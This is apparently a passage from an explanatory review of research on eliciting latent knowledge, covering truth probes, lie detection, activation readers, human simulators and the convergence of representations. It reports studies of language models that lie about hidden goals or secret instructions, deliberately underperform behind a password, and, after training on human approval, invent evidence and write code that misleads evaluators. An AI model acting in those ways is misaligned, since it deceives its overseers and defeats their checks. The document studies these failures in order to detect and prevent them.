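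These results weaken the premise that truth is salient in current models by showing that it holds only for some kinds of question. They also suggest that problems can arise before models have alien concepts, since an ordinary distraction can be enough to cause them. But the tests did not include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so they don't show that OpenAI's students would have failed on the same data. The scores for the fully unsupervised probes may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the true labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true".

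The most serious practical problem is that these methods can fail without anyone noticing. Developers need them most when they have no answer key, and in those cases a probe that tracks political leaning or a professor's opinion would produce scores that look as confident as any others.

### Getting honest answers from models that lie

Besides using probes, developers can train a model to be honest on subjects they can check, then ask it about the ones they can't. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) compared the two approaches, using five settings in which there was evidence that what a model said differed from what it knew. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone.

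| Setting | False statement | Evidence that the model knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Gives a false answer when its assigned role creates pressure to lie | Answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harm Pressure | Picks the wrong option when the user seems to want to cause harm | Answers a neutral version correctly |
| Password Lock | Gives wrong solutions to mathematics problems | Solves them when the prompt contains a password |
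| Secret Side Constraint | Denies knowing about an encrypted instruction | Follows such instructions |
| Auditing game | Denies having a hidden goal | Reveals it under some unusual prompts |

The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and fine-tuned versions of it, except in the auditing game, which used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. None of the methods could use labels from the settings. The best method fine-tuned the model on unrelated conversations in which it admitted to having harmful instructions or to lying earlier. This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary data had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement wasn't just due to the models forgetting their training to lie.

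Password Lock comes closest to the imitation that worries ARC. The researchers trained Sonnet 3.7 to imitate the answers of the weaker Haiku 3.5 unless the prompt contained the password. The honesty training and prompt recovered 58 percent of the unlocked model's performance. This shows that a strong model that has learned to imitate a weak one can move back towards its own best answers without being given correct answers on the subject. But the model had also practised giving good answers when it saw the password, so it was still regularly using its better ability. Wang and colleagues also warn that false answers are less clearly lies in this setting, since the model might believe them or hold different beliefs in different contexts.

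Anthropic's team tested lie detection by showing a model its own statement and asking whether the statement contained falsehoods. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82, which honesty training and prompting raised only to 0.88. The team concluded that training these models to lie had not reliably taught them to defend the lie in another context.

This is encouraging for models that have learned a particular lie, but a human simulator would be a harder case. If someone showed the simulator its own statement that the diamond is in the vault and asked whether the statement was true, it would say yes again, as the supervisor would. The studied models could contradict themselves because their false answers were tied to specific situations. Anthropic's team did not put much effort into building models that lie consistently and left that to future work.

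Linear probes did worse than asking the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on pairs of honest and dishonest responses from Llama 3.3 70B that reached an AUROC of 0.964 on role-played lies. The Anthropic team's closest equivalent for Haiku 3.5 scored 0.696, and the best version they found on this test scored 0.816. The probes did poorly on lies from the auditing game. The team dropped the method after these early tests, which covered only two of the five settings.

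The evidence that truth is easy to read from a model's activations is therefore less consistent than results from the quirky models suggest. A probe that worked on one model generalized badly on another. But another technique found a feature in Haiku 3.5 for "correct multiple-choice answer", and a detector built on it made no errors in Harm Pressure. A feature for correctness can therefore exist even when a general probe fails to detect it. The negative result is also preliminary, and Anthropic's team acknowledge that the methods they abandoned might work with more development.

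### Readers that answer in words

A linear probe answers one fixed question, whereas ARC's reporter is supposed to answer any question in ordinary language. Researchers have recently begun to train models that resemble this reporter. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations, and trained a language model to do it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) extended this approach by training on a broader range of tasks and testing on much less familiar ones.

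The reader starts as a copy of the model it will read. The researchers run the original model on a text and record some of its activations. They then give the reader a prompt that contains a question and a series of placeholders. After the reader's second layer, they add one recorded activation vector *v* to the internal state *h* at each placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

The factor ‖*h*‖ gives the added vector the same length as the state already there, so activations from different layers can be added without overwhelming the reader's own processing. The reader then answers the question as it would a question about ordinary text.

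About a million training examples came from three tasks:

- questions about the instructions an assistant had received, such as its tone or assigned personality
- yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, including whether a statement was true
- predicting the words just before or after the text that produced the activations

The last task needs no human labels, because the text supplies the answer. Training on all three tasks gave the best results in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, which suggests that more varied training helps a reader generalize.

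The reader was tested on other researchers' models, which had been fine-tuned to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Although the reader had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, it identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It also recovered hidden instructions 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent. On two of the three types of secret, it did at least as well as the best methods without access to activations. The best of those methods simply had the model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

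A trained reader could answer many questions correctly without reading any of the model's knowledge. Li and colleagues (2025) raised the concern that a reader might reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that text. This shortcut closely resembles the human simulator's reliance on visible evidence.

To test whether readers recover more than the text of a prompt, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then prompted them with only a person's name. A reader that recovered just the text could only guess the person's favourite food. With open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent before the reader was trained to about 14 percent afterwards. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35 percent. The readers were therefore getting at least some information that was not in the text. It is hard to tell how much more was available, because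 the fine-tuned open models themselves answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

The readers also make frequent mistakes, and because they aren't trained to express uncertainty, they usually give an answer even when they have little basis for one. A user can't check the answer by examining the reader's reasoning, because the reader is a large network whose workings nobody has explained. A reader may help people audit another model, but they then have to trust the reader as well.

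### What the label-writers could have known

None of the readers' training labels contained the secret words or the invented biographies, so in a limited sense the readers reported facts that their label-writers had not known. But these were ordinary facts that people had planted, so the researchers had an answer key and anyone could have understood the answers. The main tests of Activation Oracles included no facts that people had yet to discover, or that were represented in concepts people lack. The tests support the premise that current models hold much of their knowledge in a form that is easy to put into words, but they don't show what happens when knowledge is not in that form.

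Anthropic's experiment with encrypted instructions is somewhat closer to ELK. An overseer without the key could not tell whether the model was lying about the instructions, and the honesty training included nothing about the encryption. But a decrypted instruction might be as simple as treating each moment as high drama, which a person can easily understand.

The tests also gave the readers no reason to report a mistaken label-writer's view. The people who labeled tone, sentiment and personality had no false beliefs about the secret words, so a reader that imitated them would not have produced an answer about those words. In the training task on whether statements are true, however, a reader could learn either what is true or what a fact-checker would conclude.

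## How cheaply current models can predict their supervisors

The usual explanation for benign generalization relies on the salience of truth and on imitation being difficult for current models. Three abilities are easy to confuse here: predicting what people say, representing what a person believes separately from what is true, and holding that representation in a form that a reporter can use after a small adjustment. Only the third would make imitation easy in the way the argument requires, and researchers have studied it least.

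### Predicting what people say

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. They froze the original parameters and trained small added matrices with about 105 million parameters, 0.15 percent of the model's size. Training took five days on one graphics processor. In all but one experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than specialised psychological models did.

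The researchers scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made. Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58, so fine-tuning raised the typical probability from 56 percent (e<sup>−0.58</sup>) to 64 percent (e<sup>−0.44</sup>). The specialised models reached 57 percent, which Llama nearly matched without fine-tuning. In logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of Centaur's training, the typical probability rose only from about 15 to 19 percent.

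Without fine-tuning, models predict groups of people moderately well. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, gave 45 models questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic games, and asked what share of a group chose each option. In its basic form, their score is

S = 100 × [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)],

where P is the group's real distribution of answers, Q is the model's prediction and U is an even split between the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If 80 percent of a group answer yes and a model predicts 62 percent, the two distances are 0.18 and 0.30, and the score is 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero, worse than guessing an even split.

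The trend matters more than the best score, since these models date from 2025 or earlier. Within each family, scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored −12 with 3 billion parameters, 24 with 32 billion and 28 with 72 billion. Across models, scores correlated at 0.94 with performance on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. This supports the prediction that more capable models will better anticipate their supervisors. Letting a model reason for longer before answering did not help.

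Predicting one particular person is much harder. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its predictions with that participant's answers in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with the error expressed as a share of the answer scale.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
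|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Adding five hundred answers to demographic facts barely improved accuracy. But a human simulator may not need this kind of detail, because if many labellers share a mistake, a reporter can fit their labels by predicting the typical labeller. The size of people's responses can be harder to predict than their direction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects in a survey about how accurate claims seem, but did not consistently match their size.

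### Imitating someone who knows less

In the cases that matter for ELK, the supervisor knows less than the model, and models often fail when prompted to play such a person. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked six models to answer reading questions as a typical Norwegian pupil of ten or eleven would, and compared them with 2,359 real pupils aged eight to eleven. The pupils answered 69 percent of the questions correctly, and the models answered 96 to 99 percent correctly. The more capable models tended to be further off, and random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores more closely than the models did.

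This is weaker evidence than it looks that models can't imitate weak supervisors. Suppose that on every question, 69 percent of pupils answer correctly. The most common answer is then always right, so a model that perfectly predicted it would score 100 percent. Training a reporter on labels rewards it for predicting the likely label, not for reproducing the spread of scores in a class. A test of imitation would have to look at the questions most pupils get wrong and check whether models choose the same wrong answer.

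Other work on simulated pupils has found similar problems. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, abandoned an assigned misconception at almost any sign of correction and solved the problem from their own knowledge. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this tendency "competence leakage" and links it to training models to be helpful and accurate. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models without such training reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them.

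Nearly all these failures come from prompting, whereas a reporter learns from labels. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) cites a large body of work, mostly in mathematics, in which researchers fine-tuned models to predict students' errors reliably. Fine-tuning gives a model examples of the mistakes, while a prompted model has to suppress the correct answer without seeing what should replace it. The failures of prompted models therefore give little assurance about the children's labels that OpenAI's team proposed as a test.

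### Telling a person's belief from the truth

A model could predict common answers without representing anyone's beliefs. To look for these representations, researchers use stories in which a character misses an important event. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B such stories, each with a statement about, for example, what the pitcher contained. They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They trained some probes to detect whether the statement was true, and others to detect whether the character would think it was.

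Probes could read the truth from many attention heads across many layers. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads but exceeded 80 percent accuracy on a small group in the middle layers. Some heads encoded both the truth and Noor's belief, so a probe could tell whether the belief was correct. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations along a direction representing "true to the character, false in fact". The model's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33 to 66 percent, while its accuracy on questions where the character was right fell from 95 to 85 percent. The model evidently used these features, but poorly without this intervention.

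*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later found that probes could also decode a character's beliefs in models that process video. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes evidence that models represent reality fairly stably, while their representations of other people's beliefs change with wording that should make no difference. If the same is true of beliefs about a supervisor, current models' representations of those beliefs would be a less dependable source of answers for a reporter than their representations of reality.

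*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how models keep belief and reality apart. It uses simple stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and identifies two components in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A "slot" stores the colour, whether it comes from Anna's belief or from reality. A "router", active at the point where the model has to answer, selects which of the two colours the model gives.

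To separate the two components, the researchers copied a small part of the model's internal state from one text to another. Copying the slot changed the colour in the answer, and a slot found using questions about belief controlled answers about reality almost as well. Copying the router switched the answer between the true colour and the one Anna believed in every case tested, without bringing in a colour from the other text. The routers for belief and reality were close to perpendicular, and neither was a good substitute for the other.

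Belief and truth can therefore be separated in these models, but mainly at the point where the model chooses between them. A reporter that learned to read only the slot might give either. Models completed "The cup is" with the true colour in 75 to 100 percent of cases, so they defaulted to reality. The ability to infer a character's beliefs from what the character saw appeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters, far below the size of current leading models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found that the model makes this inference by going back to the action the character observed and retrieving the resulting state of the object.

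Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found the same arrangement for texts about paintings, memories and hypothetical situations, so this machinery may not be specific to minds. A model that has learned to keep a novel's facts separate from real ones may therefore already have much of what it needs to keep a supervisor's beliefs separate from its own knowledge.

### What a reporter would have to learn

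No one seems to have directly measured how hard it would be for a reporter to give its supervisor's beliefs instead of the truth. The closest evidence is from the router experiments, where an eight-dimensional part of an internal state with thousands of dimensions was enough to switch answers from reality to belief. This suggests that a reporter could learn the switch with a small adjustment. But the story in these experiments names Anna and either states her belief or describes what she saw. A reporter's training data may not mention the supervisor, in which case the reporter would have to work out what the supervisor would conclude from the evidence.

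Centaur gives only a rough measure of how much training a model needs to predict real people. The researchers chose to add 105 million parameters, and far fewer might have been enough. They also trained it on 160 kinds of experiment, many of which asked participants to choose between uncertain rewards and so involved no mistaken belief to copy. Nobody trained a matching set of parameters to report the truth about the same material, so we can't tell from Centaur whether predicting people would have taken less training than reporting the truth.

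A model also may not be able to act easily on a belief that can be decoded from it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found beliefs in the activations of models playing games such as simplified poker. When the researchers shifted these beliefs towards the truth, the models' moves changed only slightly and unreliably. Training might strengthen the connection between beliefs and moves, but an experimenter can't assume it is already there.

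On this evidence, current models have at least a rough model of human belief, and it improves with scale. It remains unclear whether a reporter could use that model more easily than it could use the truth. The size of the difference matters because systematic label errors can tip the balance towards imitation when honesty has only a small advantage.

### Training on human approval

If models can learn what their supervisors will accept, we should sometimes see this when they are trained on human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, rate highly. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Human evaluators had three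 minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and the researchers compared their judgments with the correct ones.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Reading, human judgments of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% |

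Approval rose in all three cases, but the models became hardly any more accurate. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators were about 24 percentage points more likely to accept the wrong answer after training. The trained model learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write consistent but false arguments. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

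This resembles the human simulator because training rewarded the evaluator's approval, and the outputs moved towards that approval instead of the truth. The evaluator for the programming task was especially simple. The researchers had noticed that people tended to write only two or three easy tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest ones. A model could satisfy this evaluator without any broader understanding of what people believe.

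For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that either model learned a human simulator. Reinforcement learning can favour persuasive habits by trial and error, without the model representing the evaluator's beliefs. These were 7-billion-parameter models on hard tasks, so they may not have known the right answers, as a model in an ELK counterexample must. The models also changed what people believed by arguing with them, which a human simulator doesn't have to do.

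Wen and colleagues also tried a probing method that had detected deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. On these misleading outputs it did no better than chance. The failure would be worrying if the models knew their answers were wrong, but they may not have known, in which case the probe had no such knowledge to detect.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

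*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, tries to make good use of a model's ability to adapt to its evaluators. During training, each prompt describes how good or how biased the feedback will be. After training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator that the model never encountered. The hope is that the model will attribute the flaws in its training signal to the flawed evaluators and not repeat them for the ideal one.

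The first experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political texts written from two progressive and two conservative viewpoints. One version was trained with the correct viewpoint label on each text, a second with no labels, and a third with randomly shuffled labels. At test time, the researchers asked for unbiased treatment of paired questions from opposing sides. The version trained with correct labels was even-handed on 64.8 percent of the pairs, compared with about 50 percent for each of the others. The original Llama scored 82.0 percent, so the correct labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased texts. An AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training texts graded the results, which may have influenced the scores.

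The second experiment is closer to ELK because the model could surely do the task. Qwen2.5-7B had to label a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem as right or wrong. Its reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, which varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 during training.

| User's answer | Reward for saying "correct" | Reward for saying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1, or *s* if *s* is above 1 | 0 |
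| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

The labelled model was given *s* as a percentage, with 1.5 shown as 100 percent, and the test used 0 percent. It was right 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the model without labels and 48.4 percent for the one with random labels. It wrongly agreed with the user in 21.6 percent of cases, compared with about 48 percent for the others. Results varied widely across the nine training runs. In six, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in three it stayed as agreeable as the original model.

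The reward makes this result less surprising. Without labels, agreeing with a wrong answer and rejecting it both earned an average of 1. A model that always agreed therefore did as well as one that checked every sum, so the reward did not push the model away from its original behavior. The original model had wrongly agreed in 47.4 percent of cases, almost as often as the model trained without labels. With labels, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than agreeing with it whenever *s* was below 1, which was half of the training range. The 0 percent label was new, but it continued a pattern from training in which stricter evaluators rewarded correct answers.

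When the researchers varied the label, the labelled models became more agreeable as the described evaluator became more suggestible, while the controls hardly responded. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to adjust its answers to a short description of its evaluator. The experiment provides no evidence that a model infers such a description when the prompt omits it.

The main doubt is how a model will respond to a label describing an evaluator that has never existed. The paper acknowledges that the model may use the label only to identify which real procedure is judging it, and ignore the ideal the label describes. It replies that the label should still have some influence, because the model is uncertain about its evaluators and the label gives it information. ARC had considered a similar proposal in its contest, in which training labels carry a number showing how careful the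 human judge was, and the developer finally asks for answers matching a very high number. ARC was concerned that the simplest way to fit such data may be to model the process that produced it, which would give bad answers for a number the process could never produce.

In the SmartVault, asking for ideal oversight might then yield the verdict of the most careful inspection team the owners ever assembled, and that team could still miss an attack through the transistors. The method could also fail if developers describe their own feedback wrongly. The paper argues that describing how one gave feedback is easier than giving feedback that is always right. This seems true of known weaknesses such as suggestibility, but developers can't describe a weakness they don't know about.

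### Keeping the reporter blind to minds

One entrant in ARC's contest proposed the opposite approach, a reporter that cannot model people at all. Engineers would first train a human simulator on purpose, giving it the predictor's internal state and rewarding it for predicting how a person would explain an answer. They would then train the reporter to answer questions, penalizing it whenever a third model, the detector, could predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's. The entrant argued that a reporter could easily disguise its answers or weights, but that simulating a person without leaving traces in its activations would be harder.

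ARC's objection to related proposals also applies here, because a sufficiently scrambled simulation might leave no trace that the detector could learn to recognize. The penalty would also affect honest reporters, because when a person is right about the diamond, anything in the reporter that represents the diamond's location also helps predict what the person believes. The penalty distinguishes honesty from imitation only in cases where the two would give different answers, so engineers would need to include enough of these among the unlabelled cases.

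A deeper difficulty is that the predictor needs a model of people to anticipate what thieves, guards and owners will do. Removing that model would make its forecasts worse, but leaving it in place lets the reporter use it too. The router experiments suggest that the reporter's access might be blocked selectively, because the switches for belief and reality were nearly independent. They also show that a reporter might have to relearn very little to regain access. And a reporter with no access to a model of people could not answer legitimate questions about what they believe, such as whether the guard has noticed the theft.

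## Whether a model's concepts move away from human ones

Honest translation becomes more work only if capable predictors represent the world using concepts that people don't use. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, and much of the evidence compares models with one another rather than with people.

### Three kinds of mismatch

In the simplest ontology mismatch, the predictor works at a lower level than people do, as when it tracks atoms instead of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful as examples but think they are unlikely to occur. They also expect them to be relatively mild, because scientists might well learn the predictor's physics by working out how the parts it describes make up familiar things, and a suitable penalty in training would probably select the right translation from the predictor's concepts to human ones.

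A predictor could also work at a more abstract level and leave out things that matter to people. ARC imagines an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about ideas and societies, without considering what any individual wants or believes. The AI should also be good at predicting what individual people say, so those principles must have implications for individuals. But if the implications are hard to work out, training may produce the human simulator before the translator.

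The mismatches that worry ARC most are messy ones, in which the predictor's working parts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts. Such a predictor might mix beliefs about the world with rules of thumb about how to think, or reason from a mass of correlations that has no hierarchy. If a predictor reasons about atoms, a translator can use the fact that objects are made of atoms, but a messy predictor's parts may have no such relationship to human concepts. ARC points to large language models, in which researchers recognise some internal structures but fail to recognise many others. ARC also considers it plausible that the models mostly use human concepts that nobody has identified yet, but it suspects that people who expect familiar concepts lack imagination, because structures that people have no words for are hard to picture.

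An invented example shows how a model can hold an answer that is hard to read. The vault contains two identical boxes, one with the diamond and one with a fake. One box sits on a pedestal, and guards sometimes swap the two. For each shift, the predictor stores a 1 if the guards swapped the boxes and a 0 if they didn't. It works out which box is on the pedestal only when a forecast depends on it, such as when a jeweller is about to test the stone. Suppose the diamond starts on the pedestal. After two shifts, it is there if the records are 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, and the fake is there if they are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. A linear probe can get at most three of these four cases right. After 20 shifts, if swaps are as likely as not, someone who reads 19 of the records still has no idea where the diamond is, even though the predictor forecasts every test correctly.

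The rule in this example is short, because a translator only has to check whether the number of swaps is even. But in a messy predictor, the meaning of each record might depend on many others, and there might be no short way to state the rule. So when a simple probe fails, the model may still encode the answer.

### Why good predictors might share concepts

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect the opposite. Most details of a system have no effect on anything far away. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer can work out how hard it pushes on a piston from a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. Wentworth conjectures that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many sorts of learning system would arrive at roughly the same ones. If he is right, any good predictor of the vault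 will have a concept close to "diamond", and a translator only has to find it. The hypothesis gives less assurance about how the predictor stores that concept, which was the difficulty with the two boxes.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a related claim that researchers can measure. They propose that networks trained on different data, and for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons:

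- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves less room for differences.
- Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen with size.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. The world consists of discrete events, and a model learns a vector for each observation by judging whether pairs of observations occurred close together. With enough data, the inner product of the vectors for *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

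log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

If two events each have a probability of 10 percent and occur together 4 percent of the time, rather than the 1 percent expected by chance, their pointwise mutual information is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, pictures occur together as often as the matching descriptions do, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on text arrive at the same inner products.

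The proof fails when an observation leaves something out, and ELK is about such cases. If a camera shows the same picture before and after a theft, a witness who trusts the camera will describe both situations the same way. Huh and colleagues accept that models can't fully converge if their inputs carry different information, and suggest that the information the inputs share may limit how closely the models can agree. The theoretical case for convergence is therefore weakest for facts that supervisors cannot observe.

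### What the similarity scores measure

Huh and colleagues compared an image model with a language model using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the image model represented most similarly and the ten whose captions the language model represented most similarly. The score is the fraction of pictures that the two lists share, averaged over all 1,024 pictures. A picture whose lists share three of their ten entries scores 0.3, while chance would give about 0.01.

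Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the image models. In a separate test of 78 image models, those that solved more visual tasks resembled one another more. But the highest similarity score between a language model and an image model was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh's team left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. They also cite work in which a single linear map connected an image model to a language model well enough to answer questions about pictures. That result is more encouraging for ELK because it concerns how hard it is to translate between two models' representations.

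Raw scores can rise with a model's size even if the representations are unrelated. Some measures give higher scores to wider networks by chance, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more opportunities for a lucky match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions and recomputing the whole comparison. They then rescaled each raw score *s*:

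corrected score = max[(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0],

where τ is a level that only about 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceed. If τ is 0.2, a raw score of 0.3 becomes 0.125.

After the correction, a standard measure of how a model arranges all the items relative to one another mostly lost its trend. Its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the best match over layers can itself remove the trend, so whether models converge overall is still open.

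Even the agreement about neighbours may be shallow. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that in a set of 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. Among millions of pictures, the image model might match a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still about 800 times what chance would give, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. Agreement between image and language models held steady only if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, which tests for broad categories. Longer captions increased the overlap, but the benefit levelled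 off at 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the link with capability had flattened among newer language models, when they measured capability by tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes some of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with an image model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test when people had written detailed captions, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. Agreement also rose above 0.3 with the detailed captions, though agreement between models of the same type reached about 0.5. These results support the link with capability, but they don't show that the models agree on fine detail, because the paper again uses sets of 1,024 pictures.

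The SmartVault problem depends on a fine distinction between a diamond and a convincing fake. The two belong to the same broad category and look alike in a picture, and someone fooled by the fake would caption both the same way. Two models could represent gems, guards and doors identically and still represent this difference in unrelated ways.

### Similarity to people

None of these scores compares a model with a person. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what they converge to. People take the photographs and write the captions, so the models could resemble each other partly because they learn from human choices. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds are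 possible. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that larger models should match recordings of brain activity more closely if human brains share the common representation.

Direct comparisons with human judgment have given less support to the idea that scale brings models closer to people. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023) compared image models with people on the task of picking the odd one out of three objects. A model's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched people's choices, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Fitting a linear transformation to some of the human choices improved the match considerably, including on other datasets. The networks therefore already contained much of the information people used, weighted differently, and a simple transformation could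 recover it.

*Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Fel et al., 2022) measured which parts of a picture people and networks relied on to recognise an object. The more accurate networks were less like people in this respect. But training networks to rely on the same parts as people also made them more accurate, so accuracy did not require the difference. Both studies tested image models from several years ago on objects that anyone can name, so they provide little evidence about what a strong language model does with a subject that nobody understands.

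### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach those concepts to people.

They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activations. In any position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. If *z*⁺<sub>*t*</sub> and *z*⁻<sub>*t*</sub> are the activations at step *t* of a preferred and an inferior line, the researchers looked for the sparsest *v* that satisfied

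*v* · *z*⁺<sub>*t*</sub> ≥ *v* · *z*⁻<sub>*t*</sub> at every step.

Such a direction represents something the preferred plan increases, and reversing the inequality gives a direction for something the plan avoids. The study used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves, to focus on advanced knowledge.

They then tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions involving the concept. The student trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. Next, the researchers kept only directions that they could reconstruct better from the activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, leaving about 1.7 percent of the original candidates. Many of the rejected candidates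 probably stood for well-known ideas or applied to a single position, so rejection does not show that a concept was alien.

Four of the world's best grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They then found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one position, most players would capture with a rook to continue an attack on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles.

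People can therefore learn some of what a superhuman system knows, but the method made this outcome more likely. It kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, and it could find only those that correspond to a single direction, so it would have missed most of what a messy predictor knows. The concepts it kept seem to be new arrangements of ideas that grandmasters already had. The players also learned to choose moves, and a move is easier to check than a reporter's claim about an unobserved fact.

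### Interpretations that make the supervisor right

Even if a predictor has a good concept of a diamond, training has to connect the word "diamond" to it. Mathematical logic can describe how this could go wrong. An interpretation of a language assigns each word to something in a chosen domain, and a sentence is true under that interpretation if it holds for the things assigned. A reporter is in effect an interpretation whose domain is the predictor's network. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the supervisor's answers true, and the intended one may not be the only one that does. For example, training might attach "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a reflection that happened to be present whenever the diamond was.

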